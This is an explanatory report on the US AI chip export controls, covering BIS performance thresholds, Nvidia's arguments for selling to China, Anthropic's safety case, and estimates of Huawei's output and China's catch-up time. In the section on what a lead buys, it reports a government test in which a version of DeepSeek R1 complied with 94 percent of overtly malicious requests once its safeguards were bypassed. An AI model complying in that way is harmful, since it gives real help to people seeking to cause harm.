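# The dispute between Nvidia and AI safety advocates over US chip export controls

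## What the controls restrict and how they have changed

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run large artificial intelligence models. The restrictions began in October 2022 and mainly target China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Exporters need a license to sell chips above a certain performance level to Chinese buyers, and until January 2026 BIS refused these licenses by default.

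Nvidia, the world's leading designer of these chips, has the most money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, support the controls, as do researchers at several think tanks. They argue that the controls keep democracies ahead and give them time to make AI safe. During the dispute, BIS has rewritten the rules about once a year, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

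### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is close to meaningless. Training means repeatedly feeding in huge amounts of data, scoring the results and adjusting the weights to improve the next results. Nearly all of this computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An AI chip performs many thousands of these steps at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

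No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Chips in such a cluster constantly exchange partial results, so slow links leave them idle.

When a chip runs a finished language model, its speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, which is how much data it can read from memory per second. The model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment. It often finishes the arithmetic before the next weights arrive.

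A regulator can restrict a chip's arithmetic speed, the speed of its links to other chips, or its memory bandwidth. BIS has restricted each of these at some point, and Nvidia has twice responded with a chip for China that scored low on the measure then in force and high on the others.

The controls can work only because so few companies can make AI chips. The chips hold billions of transistors and depend on some of the most sophisticated factories in the world, as well as on scarce high-bandwidth memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia does not own such factories and relies chiefly on TSMC in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in a foreign factory can still need a US license if American technology, software or tools were used to make it.

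### How BIS measures a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length keeps a manufacturer from lowering or raising the score by quoting a different format. If formats give different scores, the highest counts.

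Data sheets usually state speed in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), a figure that already includes the factor of 2. The calculation then shrinks to teraFLOPS times bits. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work when the caps of 2025 were drawn up, reaches about 989.5 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more chips that were small and dense but each stayed under the TPP limit. A TPP of 1,600 also puts a chip in the top class if its density is 5.92 or higher. A second, lower class starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP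 of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 fits underneath all of these lines. Its speed on 16-bit numbers is about 148 teraFLOPS:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its chip area is roughly 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic power. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) described it as explicitly designed to comply with earlier US curbs. However, TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it was much better for running models than its TPP suggests.

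| Chip | TeraFLOPS at 16 bits | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | License needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | License needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Free until the October 2023 revision |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, then by license |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
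| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

### From the first controls to the H800

BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, and it restricted equipment China could use to make such chips itself. BIS said it wanted to keep China from using the chips for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and mass surveillance. The rule took effect quickly, without a public comment period beforehand. When companies later asked for longer notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

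Under the 2022 controls, a chip needed a license only if it combined high arithmetic performance with links that could move 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, described this as a clever tweak followed by a new label.

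A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, closed that route. It replaced the old test with the simpler one based on TPP and density, so slower links no longer kept a chip outside the controls. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card popular with gamers, and that buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam would now need licenses too.

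In that document, BIS answered a comment from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. The first round of comments thus already included Huang's best-known argument. BIS wrote that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and would keep the controls as focused as it could.

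### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its focus from China to the rest of the world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required a license to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

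The first tier consisted of eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. The third tier consisted of China and other countries under a US arms embargo, for which nothing changed. All other countries were in the second tier. CSIS pointed out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen, and left NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states out of the first tier.

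BIS capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government that gave the US security assurances could have its cap doubled. Any one buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without using up the national quota. Data center operators that passed a demanding security review could go well beyond the cap. Their limit per company and country was set to rise from about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose those limits to stay roughly twelve months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

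An American company that wanted blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the first tier. The rule also placed the first controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

A country that put its whole national quota of 50,000 H100s into a single cluster and ran it at 40 percent of peak speed could have carried out 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. But the quota was fixed in TPP, so it covered fewer chips as they became more powerful. CSIS calculated that it would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300. The cap would have slowed these countries more with each new generation of chips, without ruling out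 a large model altogether.

None of this came into operation. Two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status." The rule was still law a year later, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. Most of it was formally repealed only by the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting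 GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the caps never applied to any buyer, claims about the good or harm they would have done rest on forecasts.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor on sales to China itself. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The new requirement closed the gap left by TPP. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited a risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold inventory and purchase commitments, in a quarter in which it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s.

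The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its revenue from the sales in exchange. Sales did not recover immediately. Fortune reported that in the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in China were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

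On December 8, 2025 Trump made a much larger concession, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, at 4.8 terabytes per second. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the chip previously allowed, which was designed to stay under the limits.

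BIS put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The B200, at a TPP of about 36,000, remains out of reach. An exporter has to show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
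- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of the number shipped to customers in the US;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested samples from each shipment.

The volume limit is loose by the standards of a year earlier. If a chip had sold 200,000 units in the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could license 100,000 for export to China, about twice the number of H100 equivalents that the Diffusion Rule would have let Switzerland import under its basic cap by 2027. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a bureau statement, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem," an argument close to Nvidia's own.

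### Who stands where

The dispute is only roughly one of industry against safety advocates. Anthropic defends the controls on safety grounds, but it is also a large AI company that competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that are in short supply, so the controls serve its business too. Many other supporters care mainly about military security, the reason BIS gave in 2022, rather than AI safety in Anthropic's sense. Critics of one rule do not necessarily oppose the rest. CSIS accepted the aim of keeping advanced chips from China but feared that the Diffusion Rule would drive middle-tier countries away from the US. Oracle, a cloud company with $6.5 billion of planned investment in Malaysia, campaigned against the same rule for more commercial reasons. The Trump administration fits neither camp. It opened the Chinese market to the H200 in January 2026 and restricted Chinese companies'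 use of chips in foreign data centers ten months later.

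## Nvidia's case for selling widely

Nvidia has made much the same argument against every version of the controls, whether the rule covered most of the world or only China. The company and Huang claim that the United States gains when other countries run AI on American chips, and that developers who build on Nvidia's products tend to keep using them. They also warn that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected market from which to expand abroad. Someone can accept the first claim and still want to keep the best chips out of China, as Anthropic does.

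### American chips around the world

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, attacked the Diffusion Rule's country-by-country limits in a January 2025 statement. He wrote that companies and universities everywhere were using AI on American technology to improve health care, farming, manufacturing and teaching, so growth abroad and American influence rose together. Bureaucratic control over who could buy, he argued, would squander that advantage. Finkle also complained that the rule would control technology already present in gaming PCs. That was an exaggeration, since the rule let each buyer import a limited number of chips a year without a license.

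Huang usually makes the point by describing AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In a December 2025 talk, transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he argued that the country that applies a technology first and most widely gains the most from it. His example was electricity, which he said Britain invented and the United States put to use faster. A year later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest number, and open models matter for the freedom to innovate.

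Both sides agree on much of this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also treats the worldwide distribution of American AI as something the US has to win. They disagree about whether China should be among the customers, and the benefits of adoption elsewhere do not settle that question. For example, a hospital in Kenya gains nothing from an H200 sold in Shanghai. While chips are scarce, the hospital may wait longer for its own because the January 2026 rule on H200 sales protects only American customers from such delays.

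### Why developers stay with Nvidia

Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software platform. Developers want their programs to run on as many machines as possible. Every large cloud company has Nvidia chips, and Huang says several hundred million are in use, so it makes sense to write for CUDA first. Each new program gives the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting code and tuning it again for different hardware.

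Huang says that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the US should not give them up. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described his fear that Chinese companies, the largest contributors of open models, might tune those models to Huawei's chips. A model downloaded by a buyer in the Middle East or Africa would then run best on Huawei hardware, giving the buyer a reason to choose that hardware too.

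Patel objected that large AI companies already switch between chips. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work. Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without creating lasting dependence, and that Chinese brands now dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang answered. He argued that a driver can change brands from one day to the next, whereas the x86 and ARM processor designs have lasted because so much software depends on them.

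Huang is right that switching chips is harder than switching cars. But that difficulty mainly holds back buyers who are free to choose, and the US and Chinese governments both restrict what Chinese buyers can choose. According to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025. Despite CUDA, Nvidia's share fell to 55 percent from the 95 percent it claimed before the restrictions.

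Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the US if a model from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, came out on Huawei first. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reported that both Nvidia and Huawei supported DeepSeek's V4 model from the day it was announced. So far, the leading Chinese developers seem to be keeping both Nvidia and Huawei as options.

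CUDA's pull is probably strongest in training. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing said that domestic chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a finished model, but that training a new flagship model requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making Chinese chips look good, which makes the admission about training more credible.

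### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In January 2026, days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Amodei called such sales "crazy" in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Patel put a version of this to Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy." Patel then switched the comparison from weapons to enriched uranium, which has both peaceful and military uses and which the US would not send to other countries no matter how many warheads it had itself. His question reflected a worry about models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced but kept from general release because the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. With more American chips, a Chinese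 developer might build such a model sooner and run many more copies of it.

Huang replied that, by the same logic, one could refuse to sell China ordinary processors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the US does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. Huang also said that China makes its own chips and already has enough of them, because Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity. He argued that the way to prevent attacks is for American and Chinese researchers to agree on what AI should not be used for, which is harder when Washington treats China as an enemy.

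Amodei's comparison of AI chips to warheads is weak as it stands, because most AI chips do ordinary commercial work and warheads have no commercial use. Patel's comparison to uranium avoids that objection, since uranium also has civilian uses. The substitution argument could still defeat it. If China can make enough chips anyway, refusing to sell costs Nvidia revenue without preventing anything.

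Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in an open market yet add nothing to what China could do without them. Huang replied that buyers with only one choice will take it. Pressed further, he conceded the main point: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He argued that the US gets more in return because Chinese developers keep building on American technology.

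Huang has since gone further, saying in a sworn interview on December 1, 2026, that selling China chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). This need not contradict his principle that Americans come first, since he had told Patel that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was for the United States.

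### Huawei's protected market

Huang's warning about Huawei rests on the history of 5G mobile networks. He said at CSIS that policy had confined Huawei to China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. In his account, Huawei grew large on those sales and then exported to the countries of the Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. Countries that built services on Huawei's networks, he said, came to depend on them. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in remarks prepared for the House interview, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

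Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry." Nvidia would collect much of that money if Washington allowed the sales, which is a good reason to check his figures against other estimates.

The claim about Huawei's home market is well supported. In May 2026 Huang acknowledged that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, Forkast reported. Wccftech cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86 percent of a $67 billion domestic market in 2030.

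It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Milton Mueller, who writes from outside the company, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms toward local suppliers. But Mueller also says the Chinese government steers companies away from Nvidia and launched a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024. Anthropic adds that Beijing's main programs for chip independence started years before the controls, and cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the concern that importing American chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, selling more chips would earn Nvidia money without holding Huawei back much.

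### How much Huawei can make

A company can hold a large share of the Chinese market and still supply little compute. Anthropic's paper puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They assume that Huawei's production rises from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the Council considered highly optimistic. Anthropic's paper omits that caveat, even though it would strengthen Anthropic's case.

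Huawei's share shrinks in this forecast even as its output doubles, because Nvidia's output grows faster. Huang told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent, so China would soon catch up. But the 20 to 30 percent figure covers the whole industry, including chips for cars and washing machines. When Patel said in the interview that Nvidia more than triples the compute it supplies each year, Huang did not dispute it.

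Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, give lower estimates. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites the Institute for Progress estimate.

| Estimate | Huawei's output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, through TrendForce | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress, through Feith | 1–2% in 2026 | US production |
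| Epoch AI, Chinese-made memory only | About 1% through 2028 | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, with heavy memory smuggling | About 11% in 2028 | Nvidia |

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. That sounds like rapid catching up. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in the compute it gets from each gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9. For 2028:

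11 × 9 = 99

Nvidia would therefore still make about a hundred times as much compute as Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but produce only a ninth as much compute.

Some analysts are more hopeful about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory one generation behind, with the Chinese manufacturer CXMT shipping in 2026 what the South Korean company SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Bernstein, whose projections Forkast reports, expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028. These forecasts are compatible with a wide gap in total compute, because the generation gap in memory does not show how much China can produce, and a country can meet its own demand for chips while producing far less compute than Nvidia.

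The same goes for Huang's own evidence. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "Millions." The Council assumed about that many for 2026, and the result was still only 4 percent. Huang's remedy for weaker chips is to connect more of them, since China has electricity to spare. This works for a single data center, but it cannot raise the national total if the factories run out of memory first.

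His better argument is that a dangerous model may not need a large share of the world's compute. The Institute for Progress's lowest estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. That is several times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a middle-tier country, and that quota alone would have been enough to train a frontier model as the rule defined it. If Beijing gathered Huawei's output in one place, it could try to train a very large model without Nvidia's chips. But it would have much less compute left for experiments and for running the model, and Patel argued that a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand.

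The comparison with 5G is also imperfect. Huawei had enough network equipment to flood foreign markets, but its AI chip output is a few percent of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers complain of shortages. A surplus like the one Bernstein expects would make Huang's warning much more serious.

### Few sales, and limits on both sides

The H200 decision has been a poor test of whether access to Nvidia's chips weakens demand for Huawei's, because Beijing restricted the purchases too. Even before Trump announced the decision in December 2025, Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia was probably the first company in history "banned on both sides."

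Nvidia said on its earnings call that licensed H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter ending July 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in its quarterly filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling some of the H200 products its licenses covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 products in the first half of its fiscal year.

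Sales then picked up. In the following quarter, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation data center chips, which include the H200, to China, Global Times reported. At that rate it would have sold nearly $10 billion a year, a fifth of the market Huang had described. But on November 17 Colette Kress, who led the company briefly between Huang's resignation and his return, said it had stopped these shipments. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

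Huang can blame Washington for only part of this. Chinese companies wanted more American chips than they got, but their own government obstructed some purchases that BIS had approved, and wider US licensing would not change that. Still, when American chips arrive for one quarter and then stop, Chinese developers have good reason to prepare to use Huawei's. American policy in 2026 may therefore have produced little of the influence Huang promises and some of the dependence on Chinese chips he warns about.

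### A few critical years or a long contest

Patel conceded to Huang that China would eventually be able to "out-manufacture everybody," but argued that the controls matter for the few critical years before then. Anthropic reasons similarly. It expects that by 2028 AI will be powerful enough to transform the economy and the military balance, and AI already helps build its own successors, so a lead can reinforce itself. It estimates that tighter controls and action against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anyone who believes this can accept that the controls strengthen Huawei in the 2030s and still think they are worthwhile.

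Huang drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If the next few years are critical, he said, it matters even more that the world's models run on American technology. When Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese model from attacking American software, he said there was "no guarantee either way," which is a weak answer to the security worry. His case is stronger if AI spreads more slowly, as electricity did, and the winners are the countries whose equipment everyone else has installed. He predicted that in a few years the US would want to sell its technology to India, Africa and Southeast Asia, and would regret giving up the world's second-largest market.

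Both sides can accept the estimates of Huawei's output and still hold their positions. According to the forecasts that favor Huang, China will meet its own demand for chips starting in about 2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by that same year.

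## The case that chip controls make AI safer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and seemed to have cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because Chinese engineers who were short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which explains why he thinks chips determine who has powerful AI. He argued a little later that a lead would also make AI safer.

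### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent.

Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level of performance. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 percent model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone increased efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total gain, including hardware, was about fourfold a year. He argues that companies spend these savings on smarter models, so their demand for chips keeps growing.

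He then applied this to DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1. The American models it resembled were about a year old, so at fourfold a year an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in training cost:

4 × 2 = 8

If V3 cost an eighth as much as the American models, it would therefore have been on trend. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the training run, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight times DeepSeek's figure is $48 million, which roughly fits. But this result depends on Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual improvement. At the 2020 rate, the trend would explain only about a 3.4-fold difference in cost. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* supports the faster pace, estimating that the same capability takes about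 six times less training compute each year.

R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The method was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Amodei expected several companies to catch up cheaply for a while, until that stage also became expensive.

DeepSeek also had far more chips than its training costs suggest. Amodei cited reports that it owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. With 50,000 such chips, DeepSeek could complete that run in about 56 hours. Developers use most of their compute for other work, including the experiments that produce ideas like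 DeepSeek's.

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, two blocs would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not have them, only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and they could use them to build still better ones. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion, so well-enforced controls would determine which outcome occurred.

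A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that China could steal the first such model. The commenter also gave the best reply, that China would probably lack the compute to run enough copies of it.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

The arguments so far are about safety only if an American lead counts as safety in itself. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei argued that the controls make AI itself safer. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how he had come to support the controls after warning for years about an AI race.

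Amodei answered that if the US and China are about equally advanced in AI, neither has a reason to slow down. He agrees with opponents of AI safety laws in the US that China would overtake a country that held itself back. With a two-year lead, however, the US could perhaps spend six months making its models safe and still be eighteen months ahead. A country can gain such a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by slowing its rival down. Amodei prefers to rely on the second as far as possible, though he admitted that it "may be futile."

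Anthropic developed the argument in its May 2026 paper on 2028, in which it hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also cites evidence that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a test it cites by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

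These figures are a good reason to prefer that American labs reach dangerous capabilities first. But they provide little evidence about whether American labs become more careful when China is further behind, and the argument about buying time depends on labs doing so.

Amodei ranked the dangers of AI in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for military superiority or repression. His second concern is misuse by others and models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. He calls chip controls the most direct answer to the first danger. He says they help only indirectly with the second, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. For the second danger, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable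 models, with China taking part. He opposes a ban on open-weight models.

Other supporters of the controls rely less on the safety argument. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself, because the country with the most chips can train the best systems, run them widely and do the experiments that lead to the next advance. CNAS (2025) argues that this should widen the gap with China. Someone who wants the US to develop AI as fast as possible could accept this argument.

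### How far chips limit capability

Chinese executives have complained about the chip shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips. A vice president at Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in May 2025.

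Yet the gap between American and Chinese models is small. In May 2026, more than three years after the first controls, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months." It attributes the small gap to smuggling, the use of chips in foreign data centers, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. According to the July statement, it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. That would seriously weaken the case for the controls, because the safety argument depends on a long lead. Anthropic replies that distillation also needs some compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it too.

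The most awkward evidence for Anthropic's position came from its own chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had credited most of the gains to using more compute in a policy paper. Both can be right, because the policy paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan covered only recent years, but the recent years matter more for a policy aimed at 2028.

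Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. The rule's basic national quota of 50,000 H100s would be enough to train such models. That is far fewer than the millions of chips in Amodei's essay, although a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more.

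Amodei's prediction was about AI smarter than nearly everyone, which may still need more compute. Developers also need chips to find better methods and to serve customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic argues in its paper that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model on this idea in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They derived that progress, measured by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, grows in proportion to compute. But they assumed that AI could not set off runaway progress through better software alone, and Amodei now worries that it might.

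Chinese labs can also use improvements that others discover. Epoch AI found that some of the most valuable ones help mainly at large scale, so a lab with few chips gains less from copying them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at that scale. Even so, latecomers seem to need much less compute to catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, but finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year using the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

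These rates make it possible to turn a lead in compute into a rough lead in time. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose that a Chinese developer can put one eleventh as much compute into a model as its American rival, never gets more, and catches up only through better methods:

years behind = log(11) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

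| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Time to make up the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimate cited by MIRI | 26 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 21 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 16 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months |

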